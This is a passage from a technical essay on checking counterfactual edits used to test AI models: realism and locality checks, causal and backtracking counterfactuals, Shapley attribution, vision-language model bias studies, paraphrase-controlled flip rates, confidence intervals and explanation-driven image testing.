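Typicality may not be the whole explanation. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found that simple images tend to get higher likelihoods, and proposed correcting for complexity. An edit that smooths or simplifies a photograph can therefore raise its likelihood while making it less realistic.

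Detectors have improved since then. In *DUO*, Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) compared 13 of them on 12 pairs of image datasets. They scored each detector by AUROC, the probability that it rates a random outside image as stranger than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table shows some of the average scores.

| Detector | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Likelihood under a diffusion model | 0.584 |
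| Likelihood corrected for complexity | 0.576 |
| Typicality test | 0.701 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.817 |
| EigenScore, the best earlier method | 0.838 |
| DUO | 0.897 |

Reconstruction error measures how far an image ends up from the original after noise is added and a diffusion model removes it. It can mislead because some unfamiliar images are easy to restore. For example, if familiar images fall into two groups and noise hides which group an image came from, the model's best guess lies halfway between them. The model then restores an unfamiliar image that lies halfway between the groups better than a familiar one. DUO also measures how strongly the diffusion model's internal features react to tiny changes in the input, which can reveal this kind of uncertainty.

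DUO separates CIFAR-10 from house numbers with an AUROC of 0.986, but it does little better than guessing (0.544) at separating celebrity faces from the everyday photographs in CIFAR-100. It also needs a diffusion model trained on the reference distribution. These benchmarks mostly compare very different kinds of image, so even a high score doesn't show that a detector would flag one badly painted traffic light in an otherwise real photograph.

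Other detectors use an ordinary classifier's confidence or internal features. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that these detectors can't work reliably, because a classifier learns only what separates its own categories. They trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and a common feature-based detector then separated dogs from these categories with an AUROC of only 0.537. Delaney and colleagues found that a digit classifier was often about 99% confident that a picture of a shirt was an eight. A model's confidence in its answer to an edited input is therefore poor evidence that the input is realistic.

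### Training a classifier to spot the edits

A more direct check is to train a classifier to tell edited inputs from real ones, as Kaushik and colleagues did with film reviews. If it does well on held-out examples, the edits have left detectable traces. An edited input and its original should both go in the training set or both in the held-out set, because otherwise the classifier may recognise a junction or a customer from training.

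The tester should also edit in both directions. If every original photograph has a red light and every edited one has a green light, the classifier can score 100% from colour alone, however realistic the edits are. Half of the originals should therefore have green lights that the editor turns red.

A score near 50% is reassuring but not conclusive, since a better classifier might find a difference. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers on features of familiar and unfamiliar images from four image models. Even with examples of both kinds, the classifiers couldn't clearly separate the harder datasets, because the features didn't contain enough of the difference. A high score doesn't necessarily invalidate the edits, because the tested model may ignore the traces that the classifier found. The check also evaluates the edits only as a set, so people still have to look at individual ones.

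### Did anything else change?

The simplest measure of locality in text is edit distance, the number of words that an editor would have to insert, delete or replace to turn x into x′. Changing "20 March" to "20 April" has a distance of one. But a small distance doesn't guarantee a small change in meaning. If a customer wrote that the parcel was for their "husband", replacing that word with "company" also has a distance of one, but it changes who will use the item and suggests that the buyer is a business, which may have different return rights. Conversely, a complete rewording can leave every fact unchanged.

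Embedding similarity compares meanings more directly. A model turns each text into a vector, and the tester measures the angle between the two vectors. This is good for catching edits that change the subject, but much less useful for catching small factual changes, because two messages about returning a parcel will probably have similar vectors even if their dates differ.

A better check is to list the facts in both versions and compare the lists. A person or an independent language model can write the lists without knowing what the editor intended. The comparison should allow differences that follow from the intended change, such as how long the customer kept the parcel.

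### Recovering the change from the image

Singhal and Rai (2026) check generated images in a similar way in *CPathOGen*. Their system generates images of stained breast-cancer tissue for testing models that predict cancer subtypes or survival. They trained it on 1.4 million image tiles from 1,114 patients. The user gives it a map of where to place five types of cell and 16 numbers that describe the cells' nuclei and colours. To make a pair, the system generates two images from the same starting noise and changes only one property in the request.

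The generator may not make the requested change, so Singhal and Rai use an image only if they can detect that change in it. The system generates eight candidate images for each cell map. A cell-detection program, CellViT++, finds the cells in each one, and the system keeps the candidate that best matches the request. The selection never uses the tested model's predictions, which avoids the circularity described above.

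CellViT++ had also supplied the training labels, so it isn't an independent check, and the researchers measured the chosen images with two other programs as well. Across 1,000 requests, the correlation between requested and recovered cell counts was 0.95 for CellViT++ and 0.91 and 0.93 for the others. When the researchers paired each request with a random real tile, the correlation was −0.03. The match was weaker for individual cell types, at 0.61 for CellViT++ and 0.53 for the other program that could tell them apart.

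When the researchers varied one property over five levels, its measured value nearly always rose and fell as requested. This is good evidence that the generator usually follows the request, but it doesn't show that the other properties stayed the same, and Singhal and Rai acknowledge that properties outside the model may change. Even the chosen candidate, the best of eight, may be poor. The check also doesn't establish that the label flipped, because nobody knows whether a tumour with larger nuclei should count as a different subtype.

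For the traffic light, a tester could ask an independent vision-language model what colour the light is, without telling it about the edit. The tester could then have it count the cars and pedestrians in both photographs.

### Shortcuts left by the editor

Even if every edit is correct, the whole set may contain a pattern that reveals the answers. Hsieh and colleagues found this in benchmarks where a model must choose between a true caption for a photograph and an altered one. Simple rules had produced many of the altered captions, such as "the grass is eating the horse". The researchers tested two text-only models, one that scores how plausible a sentence is and one that scores its grammar. On nine of ten benchmark tasks, at least one of these models beat all 17 versions of CLIP, which had access to the photographs.

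To build a better benchmark, they had ChatGPT write fluent and sensible altered captions, and people removed those that were still true. They then balanced the set. For each blind model M, they calculated the gap

g = M(true caption) − M(altered caption).

They sorted the examples by their two gaps and kept equal numbers of examples with opposite gaps. If 30 examples had certain positive gaps and only 10 had the matching negative ones, they kept 10 of each. A higher score then no longer indicated the true caption, and the accuracy of both blind models fell to about 50%.

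The balancing guarantees that result for these two models, so the result doesn't rule out other shortcuts, and Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that there may be some. They also left out captions altered with "no" or "not", which reveal the answer.

The shortcuts had distorted earlier findings about training. CLIP's accuracy on rule-made swaps was 69% after ordinary fine-tuning and 94% after fine-tuning to reject captions with swapped words. On *SugarCrepe*'s swaps, the same change in training raised accuracy only from 71% to 76%. Most of the apparent improvement had probably come from learning to spot odd captions.

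A blind baseline is easy to add to almost any test. The tester hides the evidence the model is supposed to need and checks whether another model can still answer correctly.

### Checking the parcel edit

For a set of parcel messages, the checks could go in this order:

1. **Write down the plan.** Before editing, record the arrival date, the number of days allowed, the return date and the correct answer, along with the intended change and everything that should stay the same.
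2. **Recompute the answer.** Have someone who hasn't seen the plan read the dates from the edited message. "20 April" gives 48 days, so the return is late. "21 March" gives 18 days, so that edit fails.
3. **Ask readers.** Two people answer "in time", "late" or "can't tell" without seeing the original. This should catch a message that gives 20 April but still says "only 17 days after it arrived". For a large set, an independent language model can do most of this work while people check a sample.
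4. **Compare the facts.** Only the return date and its consequences should differ. A new remark about two complaints fails this check.
5. **Check realism.** Compare the edit's perplexity with that of real customer messages, and see whether a classifier can tell the edited set from the real one.
6. **Run a blind baseline.** Give a model only the return dates. If every late return is in April, it will score perfectly without comparing any dates. The set therefore needs some April returns that are in time, such as a parcel that arrived on 25 March and went back on 20 April, and some March returns that are late.
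7. **Freeze the set.** Only then run the tested model, and keep every edit whatever the model answers.

The tester should also record how many edits failed each check. If most of the difficult edits failed, the remaining ones may be too easy to reveal much about the model.

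## When realism and changing only one thing conflict

Suppose the dashboard photograph also shows cars crossing the junction from left to right. If a tester changes only the light to green, the edit is local but the scene is odd, because cross traffic normally stops before the light turns green. Stopping the cross traffic as well makes the scene ordinary, but the edit then changes two things.

Realism and changing only one thing conflict whenever features are correlated. Some combinations of their values are common and others are rare, so changing one value in an ordinary input tends to produce a rare combination. If two features always agree, changing only one of them makes the input unrealistic. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, describe this geometrically. If n features depend on only d underlying factors (plus a little noise), the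 data satisfy n − d constraints, and changing one feature alone generally breaks them. For example, the colour of a traffic light and whether the cross traffic moves both depend on one factor, the junction's signal controller.

### Three ways to change a date

Philosophers have long argued about a similar problem. In a deterministic world, an event could have gone differently only if the laws of nature had been broken or the starting conditions had been different. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's standard account of counterfactuals has the laws broken. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) develops an account in which the laws hold and the starting conditions change.

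An invented example with two correlated dates shows the difference. A customer ordered a parcel on 1 March, received it on 3 March and sent it back on 10 April. The model correctly claims that the return is late, since the deadline was 2 April. The tester wants to make this claim false by moving the arrival date to 14 March. Deliveries normally take one to five days, so order and arrival dates are strongly correlated:

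arrival = order date + delivery time, and deadline = arrival + 30 days.

Pearl's method has three steps:

1. **Abduction.** Infer the background conditions from what happened. Here the delivery time was two days.
2. **Action.** Replace the rule for the arrival date with the fixed value 14 March. Nothing upstream changes, so the order date is still 1 March.
3. **Prediction.** Recompute everything downstream. The deadline becomes 13 April, and the return is now in time.

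The edited message describes a 13-day delivery, which this shop's customers hardly ever report.

A backtracking counterfactual keeps the rule and changes the causes. The order date and delivery time must now add up to 14 March. Many pairs do, so the method requires a measure of how small a change is. In their example, von Kügelgen and colleagues use normal distributions centred on the actual values. If r is the variance allowed for the first cause divided by the variance allowed for the second, the first cause accounts for r/(1 + r) of the change on average. If the order date is the first cause and r = 10, it accounts for 10 of the 11 days on average.

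Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Counterfactuals With Necessary Backtracking*, change the causes only as far as realism requires. Their method looks for the smallest change to the observed upstream variables for which every value v passes a test such as

ε < F(v | causes) < 1 − ε,

where F is the proportion of cases with the same causes that have a value of v or less. The test rejects values in the extreme tails, and a larger ε makes it stricter. If five days is the longest delivery that passes, the order date has to move to 9 March and no further.

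| Method | Order date | Delivery time | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 1 March | 2 days | 3 March |
| Pearl's intervention | 1 March | 13 days | 14 March |
| Backtracking, r = 10 | 11 March | 3 days | 14 March |
| Natural counterfactual, limit of 5 days | 9 March | 5 days | 14 March |

All three edits make the return on time, but the choice of edit can affect the outcome when an upstream variable also has other effects. In von Kügelgen and colleagues' example, X influences Y, and both influence Z. Raising Y from 2 to 3 gives Z = 3 under Pearl's method, but Z = 4 if a change in X accounts for the whole increase. Similarly, at the junction, making the change at the signal controller also stops the cross traffic, which affects whether the car should wait.

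Hao and colleagues give the example of a bus that brakes suddenly, making Tom fall and injure Jerry. Under Pearl's method, the counterfactual is that Tom stands still despite the braking, while under theirs it is that the bus slows down gradually. They also tested the idea on simulated data with a learned causal model. In one case they changed a variable from 0.71 to 0.19 and predicted another variable that depends on it. The prediction error was 2.31 when the changed variable's cause kept its old value and 0.03 when the cause changed too.

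That is good evidence that learned models predict badly for unrealistic combinations, but it doesn't make backtracking the better test of what caused an answer. Hao and colleagues don't claim their method is better for all purposes, and they note that a strict realism threshold can leave no solution.

People seem to use both kinds of reasoning. Von Kügelgen and colleagues cite psychological experiments in which people backtracked more when asked what would have caused a hypothetical change, and mostly didn't when asked about its effects. I think testers should also choose the method that fits their question. They should hold the cross traffic fixed to find out whether the colour of the light affects the answer, but let the traffic change as it normally would to find out how the model behaves at green lights in general.

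*Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) offers a smooth range of options between allowing backtracking and forbidding it, depending on which variables are held fixed. *A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) proves that Pearl's counterfactuals are a special case of backtracking ones if the background conditions can be recovered exactly from the data. In the parcel example, this happens when the delivery time absorbs all 11 days. A tester should therefore record which facts stayed fixed.

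### The same dispute over feature attribution

Researchers who score the importance of features have had a parallel argument about Shapley values. This method, from game theory, adds a model's features one at a time and averages each feature's effect on the output over all possible orders. The model can't run with features missing, so the method has to fill in those it hasn't added yet:

- **Interventional sampling** draws the missing features from the data without regard to the known ones.
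- **Conditional sampling** draws them from p(missing features | known features), so it uses only values that occur together with the known ones.

If the only known feature is a green light, interventional sampling will sometimes add moving cross traffic, and conditional sampling almost never will.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give the best argument for interventional sampling. Suppose a model has two inputs that are always equal, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and its output is simply the first input. When both inputs are 1, the output is ½ above average. Conditional sampling credits each input with ¼ because knowing the second input reveals the first, even though the model ignores the second. Interventional sampling correctly gives the first input ½ and the second 0. Janzing and colleagues stress that a program's inputs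 are different from the real-world features they represent. Anyone can set two inputs to different values, even if the corresponding features never differ.

Frye and colleagues make the best case for realism. They trained a neural network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it to suppress its dependence on sex. The two versions made identical predictions for 98.5% of the data, but interventional sampling gave sex an importance of zero in the second version. Conditional sampling explained both versions similarly. An auditor who relied on the interventional score could approve a model that treats men and women almost exactly as before.

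They also built artificial data in which outliers differed from normal cases only in how their first five features related to the other 15. A detector found every outlier. Interventional explanations failed to rank those five features highest in a quarter to two thirds of cases, depending on the noise, while conditional explanations failed far less often. The interventional explanations failed because randomly combining features created new outliers, an example of the general problem with unfamiliar inputs.

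Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between interventional and conditional methods depends on the purpose. In a test with loan data, they let hypothetical applicants change the features that each method ranked highest. Following the interventional ranking reduced the predicted risk of default much more, because it picked features the model used. In a second test, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional ranking found more of those 40 genes, because the model had used only some of the correlated genes and the conditional method shared credit among them.

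I find this mostly convincing, although the labels are a bit too neat. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) objects that conditional values are true to both the model and the data. It splits these values into a feature's direct effect and its effect through dependent features. The dispute is still open. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a compromise that computes the interventional quantity using only realistic combinations.

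Chen and colleagues point out that the two methods agree when features are independent. A tester can often get close to this by choosing the original carefully. At many junctions, the light stays red for a short time after the cross traffic has stopped. Turning the light green in a photograph taken then changes only one thing, produces an ordinary scene and changes the correct answer from "wait" to "drive on". If the cross traffic were still moving, "wait" would still be correct after the edit, and a model would be right to keep giving that answer.

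### Edits that contradict common knowledge

Sometimes two features are so strongly correlated that no unedited input can separate them. Nearly every chicken has two legs, so a model that says "two" may have counted the legs or may have recognised a chicken and recalled the usual number. Only an unrealistic picture can show which the model did.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, made such pictures on purpose. They used image generators to add a leg to 91 animals and to alter logos, for example by giving the Adidas logo a fourth stripe. They used code to alter flags, chessboards and other patterns. Then they asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

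The five models tested, all from 2025, answered every question about the unmodified pictures correctly. On the counterfactual pictures, their accuracy averaged 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers matched the familiar fact. Their accuracy on the counterfactual animal pictures was only 2.12%.

Several results suggest that learned associations caused a large part of the models' errors. Removing the background raised average accuracy by 21.09 points, and writing the subject's name on the picture lowered it by 2 to 6 points. A simple classifier trained on the output of the models' vision components identified the number of legs with 95.26% accuracy, so that output contained the information needed. But some of the pictures were probably hard, since people working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%.

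Vo and colleagues report that showing the models examples of altered pictures didn't help. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, attribute this to using too few examples, whose answers varied too little. They tested newer open models on five tasks, with pictures such as a three-legged peacock and a diamond-shaped stop sign. With 16 worked examples in the prompt, the largest model, Qwen3-VL with 235 billion parameters, gained 27.2 points on counterfactual pictures and 2.9 on ordinary ones.

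The pictures were hard to make. Wang and colleagues edited them with Google's Gemini. Two annotators then answered each question without knowing the intended answer, and a picture survived only if both chose that answer and approved its quality. They rejected almost half:

| Property edited | Candidates | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of legs | 302 | 110 | 36.4% |
| Spatial relation between objects | 208 | 80 | 38.5% |
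| Direction an object faces | 158 | 80 | 50.6% |
| Colour of an animal | 135 | 120 | 88.9% |
| Shape of a traffic sign | 133 | 120 | 90.2% |
| All | 936 | 510 | 54.5% |

Image generators seem to be biased toward familiar versions of things too. When Vo and colleagues asked for an Audi with five rings in its logo, the generator often drew the usual four. The failures above also include blurred and ambiguous pictures, so they don't measure this bias directly. A tester who skips the human check will mark a model wrong for correctly counting four rings in such an image.

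To control for traces of the generator, Wang and colleagues also had Gemini produce the unedited pictures, either by reproducing the original scenes without changing the answer or by generating ordinary pictures from scratch, and put both sets through the same checks. The match isn't perfect, because in at least three of the tasks the edited pictures went through Gemini once more than the unedited ones. LANCE used a similar control but also kept the real photographs for comparison.

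The improvement from worked examples shows that many of the failures didn't come from an inability to see the relevant feature. In another model, Gemma-4 31B, Wang and colleagues blocked the parts of the internal image representation that encoded the animal's identity. This raised leg-counting accuracy from 40.9% to 58.8% without any examples, and blocking the same number of random parts helped less. But worked examples helped less with four or five legs, and they didn't reliably help with counting 8 to 16 plain shapes, so weak counting also caused some of the failures.

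The examples may also have taught the models that the obvious answer is often wrong, since half were counterfactual where possible. The largest model's accuracy at counting legs in ordinary pictures fell by 6.3 points, as one would expect if it had learned this.

If a model answers "four" when shown a clear picture of a five-legged dog, its claim about that picture is false. The error also casts doubt on its explanation "I counted the legs" for ordinary dogs, even though its answers about them are right. We can't infer much from the error about how often the model miscounts in normal use, where recalling the usual number almost always gives the right answer and can even help when a leg is hidden. We also can't infer that the model would miss a green light, since red and green lights are both common and recognising a traffic light doesn't reveal its colour.

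## Turning changed answers into a verdict

After the edits pass their checks, the tester runs the model on each original and edited input and calculates the flip rate, the share of answers that changed. This rate is easy to misread because language models also change their answers when someone rewords a prompt without changing its meaning.

Yang and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, leaving out any where the patient's gender mattered. The model changed its answer on 14.9% of the questions when they swapped all the gendered words, and on 14.1% when they just reworded one sentence in each question. Chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.27), so these results don't show gender bias in that model. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the rates were 7.4% and 6.0%, a small but statistically significant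 difference (p = 0.04).

Other studies find that wording affects answers. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) reports that rewriting numbers in another format changed 63.1% of a 7-billion-parameter model's answers, which is a concern for tests that edit dates. Larger models change their answers less often, but *Brittlebench* (2026) finds that surface changes affect commercial frontier models too.

### One edit, several changes

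Yang and colleagues call a text edit a compound treatment, a term from causal inference, because every edit changes some wording along with the fact. A tester can make a patient female by changing the word "male", the pronouns or the name. If the model's answers differ between these versions, "the effect of gender" has no single value. The effect of a date can likewise depend on whether the customer writes "20 April", "20/04" or "almost seven weeks after it arrived".

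Causal inference offers three remedies. A tester can define the edit so narrowly that its versions no longer differ, check whether the effect is stable across many versions, or estimate the average effect across versions. Yang and colleagues use a form of the third and test whether the edit changes answers more than harmless rewording does.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, do something closer to the second. They built a system in which one language model looks for unexpected behaviour in another and edits prompts to find the cause. To check an effect, they describe the edit by its intent, such as "change the athlete to a musician", and have a model redo the edit from that description. About 90% of the effects recurred.

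### The paraphrase control

Yang and colleagues make a control for each edit as follows:

1. Measure the share of tokens (words and word fragments) that the edit changes.
2. Ask a language model, here GPT-5.2, to reword the original without changing its meaning, changing the same share of tokens to within half a percentage point. It gets up to 50 attempts.
3. Run the tested model on the original x, the edited input x′ and the paraphrase x″.
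4. Test whether x′ changes the output more than x″ does.

The control paraphrase should change about as much text as the counterfactual, because larger paraphrases can change more answers. When paraphrases changed 5% of the tokens in a set of patient descriptions, Llama 3.1 8B changed 6% of its answers about whether the patient could manage at home. It changed 14% of its answers when the paraphrases changed 60% of the tokens. In the parcel example, replacing "March" with "April" changes one word, so the control should also change one, perhaps "sent" to "posted".

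Yang and colleagues also tried a control that added an irrelevant sentence, such as "A family member came with me to the appointment." In *ACE-Align* (2026), changing a survey persona's education shifted the answers much more than changing an irrelevant respondent ID or name initial. For images, the nearest equivalent is to pass the original through the image generator without changing the answer, as Wang and colleagues did.

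### Measuring the change

The flip rate for N pairs is

flip rate = (1/N) Σ [f(xᵢ) ≠ f(xᵢ′)],

where f gives the model's answer and the bracket is 1 if the answers differ and 0 if they match. It ignores any change in the model's confidence that stops short of changing the answer.

Two other measures use the probabilities P and Q that the model gives to each possible answer k before and after the edit. They are the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD):

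KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(k) log [P(k)/Q(k)]

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), with M = ½(P + Q).

KL and JSD are both zero when the answer probabilities don't change. KL has no upper limit and depends on which distribution comes first. JSD is symmetric and, with base-2 logarithms, lies between 0 and 1. If the probability of "in time" falls from 95% to 85%, the answer doesn't flip, but KL is 0.073 and JSD is 0.021.

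Let d be either divergence. The test calculates, for each prompt,

Δᵢ = d(xᵢ, xᵢ′) − d(xᵢ, xᵢ″),

and a one-sided paired t-test then asks whether the average Δ is above zero. The flip rate gives only one number per dataset, so Yang and colleagues use a bootstrap instead. They draw N prompts at random with replacement, recalculate the difference between the two flip rates, and repeat this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the edits flip no more answers than the paraphrases.

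These tests compare the size of the changes but not their direction. For direction, Yang and colleagues use a regression:

yᵢ(edited) − yᵢ(paraphrase) = β · sᵢ + error.

Here y is the model's log-odds for one of two answers, and s is +1 for edits in one direction and −1 for edits in the other. The size of the coefficient β estimates how far the edit shifts y, and its sign gives the direction of the shift.

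### What survived the control

An earlier study, MedPerturb, reported that gender and writing style affect models' medical decisions. Yang and colleagues reran part of it on 100 patient descriptions, using four kinds of edit, three questions, five measures and two Llama models, for a total of 120 tests. Only five were significant after correction for multiple testing. All five involved the smaller model and "colourful" language, such as added exclamations, and none involved gender.

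Sampling the same prompt repeatedly can't replace paraphrasing. In 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed answers more than repeated sampling did. In only two of those 14 did it also change answers more than paraphrasing did.

A control this strict might hide real effects, so Yang and colleagues ran two checks. First, they swapped the patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?", which should change nearly every answer. The two models changed 87% and 96% of their answers, 84 and 96 points more than under paraphrasing. Second, the researchers asked the same question after adding one year to the patient's age, which should change nothing. Nine of the ten tests found no effect, and the tenth was borderline (p = 0.046).

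The method also detected a subtle bias. The researchers asked Qwen3-32B to name the profession of the person in each of 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses. Swapping the person's gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. But the regression showed that making the person female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, enough to turn a 50% probability into 38%. This rarely changed the answer because the model was usually very confident.

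Their null result on DiscrimEval, a set of decisions about people, is less convincing. Describing a person as Black instead of white raised Llama 3.1 70B's log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, yet the test did not find that any of 14 demographic changes affected answers more than paraphrasing did. The researchers didn't use the regression here because it fits these comparisons less directly. A test that measures only the size of changes could miss a consistent shift caused by changing race if paraphrases move answers just as far in random directions.

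The method has other limits, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge:

- **Imperfect paraphrases.** Rewording a medical description can change its emphasis or even its meaning. The paraphrases then change more answers than pure rewording would, and a real effect has to be larger to stand out. This makes the test conservative, so a null result means that the edit's effect is indistinguishable from that of the paraphrases, which is weaker than showing that it has no effect.
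- **Small samples.** With 100 descriptions, the medical tests could miss modest effects.
- **Access.** KL and JSD need the model's probabilities for each answer, which some commercial models don't reveal. They also don't suit long, open-ended answers.

The choice of control matters too. *Brittlebench* finds that paraphrases written by language models do less harm than typos or odd spacing. If an edit introduces a typo, using a clean paraphrase as the control will probably understate how much the typo alone affects the model.

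### When the answer should change

Most of these edits should not have changed the answer, so a changed answer could be a fault. When an edit reverses the claim, though, the answer usually should change. The paraphrase control shows how many answers would have changed from rewording alone.

Suppose a tester has 200 parcel messages in which the return is in time, and the model says so for all of them. Each message has an edit that should make the return late and a matched paraphrase. The model answers "late" for 146 edited messages (73%) and 20 paraphrases (10%). A later review finds that a tenth of the edits are invalid, because the new date is still within the deadline. The figures are invented:

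| | Inputs | This model answers "late" | A perfect model answers "late" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid edits | 180 | 144 (80%) | 180 (100%) |
| Invalid edits | 20 | 2 (10%) | 0 (0%) |
| All edits | 200 | 146 (73%) | 180 (90%) |
| Paraphrases | 200 | 20 (10%) | 0 (0%) |

A perfect model scores only 90%, because it correctly keeps its answer on the invalid edits, which fail to make the return late. A model that scores 98% must be wrong on at least 16 of the invalid edits. The same ceiling applies to the consistency score for contrast sets if the invalid edits keep their intended labels.

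In general, if v is the share of valid edits, h the flip rate on valid edits and u the flip rate on invalid ones, then

observed flip rate = v · h + (1 − v) · u.

If the tester knows that v is 0.9 and assumes that invalid edits act like paraphrases, so that u is 0.1, then h = (0.73 − 0.01)/0.9 = 0.8. The model kept its answer on 54 edited messages. On these figures, 18 of those answers, a third of the model's apparent mistakes, were correct because the tester's edits were invalid.

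A tenth is a realistic share. Karvonen and colleagues discarded about 10% of their claims because the edit had changed more than one thing. The share can be much higher for difficult image edits. Wang and colleagues' annotators rejected 46% of the altered pictures. Without that check, a perfect model might have scored as low as 54%, although the annotators rejected some of the pictures only for poor quality.

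Removing invalid edits is better than correcting for them afterwards. Ding and colleagues had people check 128 image edits and treated the invalid ones as missing data, not as model failures. Whoever judges whether an edit is valid shouldn't know how the model answered it.

The tester should report the flip rate on valid edits and the rate under paraphrasing separately, because a model can change its answers more often under reversal than under paraphrasing and still miss most of the reversals. With 200 pairs, for example, the difference between changing 20% of answers under reversal and 10% under paraphrasing would probably be statistically significant.

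A second control, such as moving the return to 28 March, which is still in time, can expose a model that reacts to any new date. Editing in both directions also helps. If every edit shifts the model towards "late" by the same amount, the shifts cancel out in a set with equally many edits each way, and β will be zero.

### How uncertain a small sample is

In one case from Karvonen and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B explained code that called a function with the parameters "max" and "min". The names suggested a range that the arithmetic didn't produce, and the model misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When Karvonen and colleagues renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the model misstated the range in only 1 of 30.

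The usual 95% interval for a rate p measured on n samples is p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n). Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that it is often too narrow for small samples. In their simulations, it contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time even with 100 samples. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

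The table compares the two intervals for 30 samples:

| Count out of 30 | Rate | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | −3% to 10% | 1% to 17% |
| 15 | 50% | 32% to 68% | 33% to 67% |
| 24 | 80% | 66% to 94% | 63% to 90% |
| 26 | 87% | 75% to 99% | 70% to 95% |
| 30 | 100% | 100% to 100% | 89% to 100% |

The usual confidence interval formula gives an impossible negative lower bound for 1 out of 30, and no uncertainty for 30 out of 30. The Wilson intervals for the two versions of the code are far apart, so sampling noise can't plausibly explain the effect of renaming the parameters.

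Smaller effects are harder to detect. When both rates are near 50%, chance alone can easily move the difference between two sets of 30 responses by up to about 25 points. Karvonen and colleagues therefore count an edit as having an effect only if it changes the rate by at least 50 points, and as having none if it changes it by at most 15. They leave out the cases in between, which excludes some real effects. For example, an edit that completely removes a behaviour seen in 30% of responses changes the rate by only 30 points.

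Thirty responses to one message show only how the model handles that message, so a test of how it handles messages of that kind can instead collect one response to each of 30 messages. Ten edits of the same photograph aren't independent tests, because a model that misreads the photograph may fail all of them. For such clustered data, Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian methods that model the clusters.

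### Failures and passes

An unchanged answer counts against the claim only if the edit was valid, the remaining evidence no longer supports the old answer, and the model gives the same answer when the tester samples it again. If the model gave the return date as the reason for its original answer, an unchanged answer that meets these conditions is also evidence against that explanation.

A pass is weaker evidence because it rules out only explanations under which the answer would have stayed the same. This is why Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". For example, a model that wrongly allows 40 days for returns will correctly call 20 April late, because that is 48 days after the parcel arrived. It would also pass on hundreds of messages with similar gaps. Changing the date to 10 April, 38 days after arrival, would expose the error.

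## Testing the visual evidence a model cites

In most of the tests so far, the tester decides which fact to edit. To test an explanation, the tester has to edit whatever evidence the model cited, and that differs from model to model. Ding and colleagues automated this for images and call the method Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing (EDCT). It originated in a workshop paper by Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*. The version of September 2026 works like this:

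1. **Answer and explanation.** The tester shows the model an image and a question, then asks in the same conversation for the reason behind its answer.
2. **Cited evidence.** A separate language model lists the objects and attributes that the explanation gives as support, such as "red traffic light". EDCT keeps the two most important.
3. **Edit.** The same language model writes an instruction for an image editor. It says what to keep, what to change, how the change should blend in and what to avoid.
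4. **Locality check.** Software measures how much of the image changed inside and outside the target.
5. **Second query.** The model answers the same question about the edited image and explains its new answer.
6. **Scoring.** A language model judges the new answer and the new explanation.

The second edit builds on the first, so the driving scene with the added bicycle also has the green light. Either change could explain a new answer.

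### The locality check

The new version adds a locality check, which the 2025 version lacked. The check starts by finding the target object. A detection program draws a box around the traffic light, and a segmentation program traces its outline and adds a small margin. The area inside is the mask, M. If the edit adds an object, the software draws the mask on the edited image, because the object exists only there. It then aligns the original and edited images so that a slight shift of the whole picture doesn't count as a change.

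A pixel counts as changed if its colour and edges differ enough between the images, or if the structure around it does. The software calculates two shares:

r(in) = changed pixels inside M / all pixels inside M

r(out) = changed pixels outside M / all pixels outside M

An edit passes if r(in) is above 10% and r(out) is below 30%. If it fails, the system tries once more, and about a fifth of the failed edits then pass. The score excludes edits that fail both times.

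The 10% limit has to be low because the mask covers the whole traffic light, while a good edit changes only two lamps. The 30% limit is harder to defend. Suppose the light fills 0.5% of a 1024 by 1024 photograph, or about 5,200 pixels. Up to 313,000 pixels elsewhere could then change, about 60 times the area of the light. An edit could remove a pedestrian who fills 2% of the picture without exceeding the limit.

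30% is fairly demanding, though, given how image editors perform. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Edit-GRPO* that the editor FLUX.1 Kontext left only about 58% of the pixels outside the target nearly unchanged. Training it to leave the surroundings alone raised this to 60%. If EDCT counted changes in the same way, a typical edit by this model would fail. EDCT uses newer editors and aligns the images first, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

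Newer editors are still imprecise. *PaintBench* (Xu, Brown and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 of them on tasks with exactly one correct result, such as recolouring one shape among several. Its score divides the number of correctly edited pixels by the number that should have changed plus the number changed by mistake. The best editor averaged 17.1%, and scores were lower when the target was small, as a traffic light usually is.

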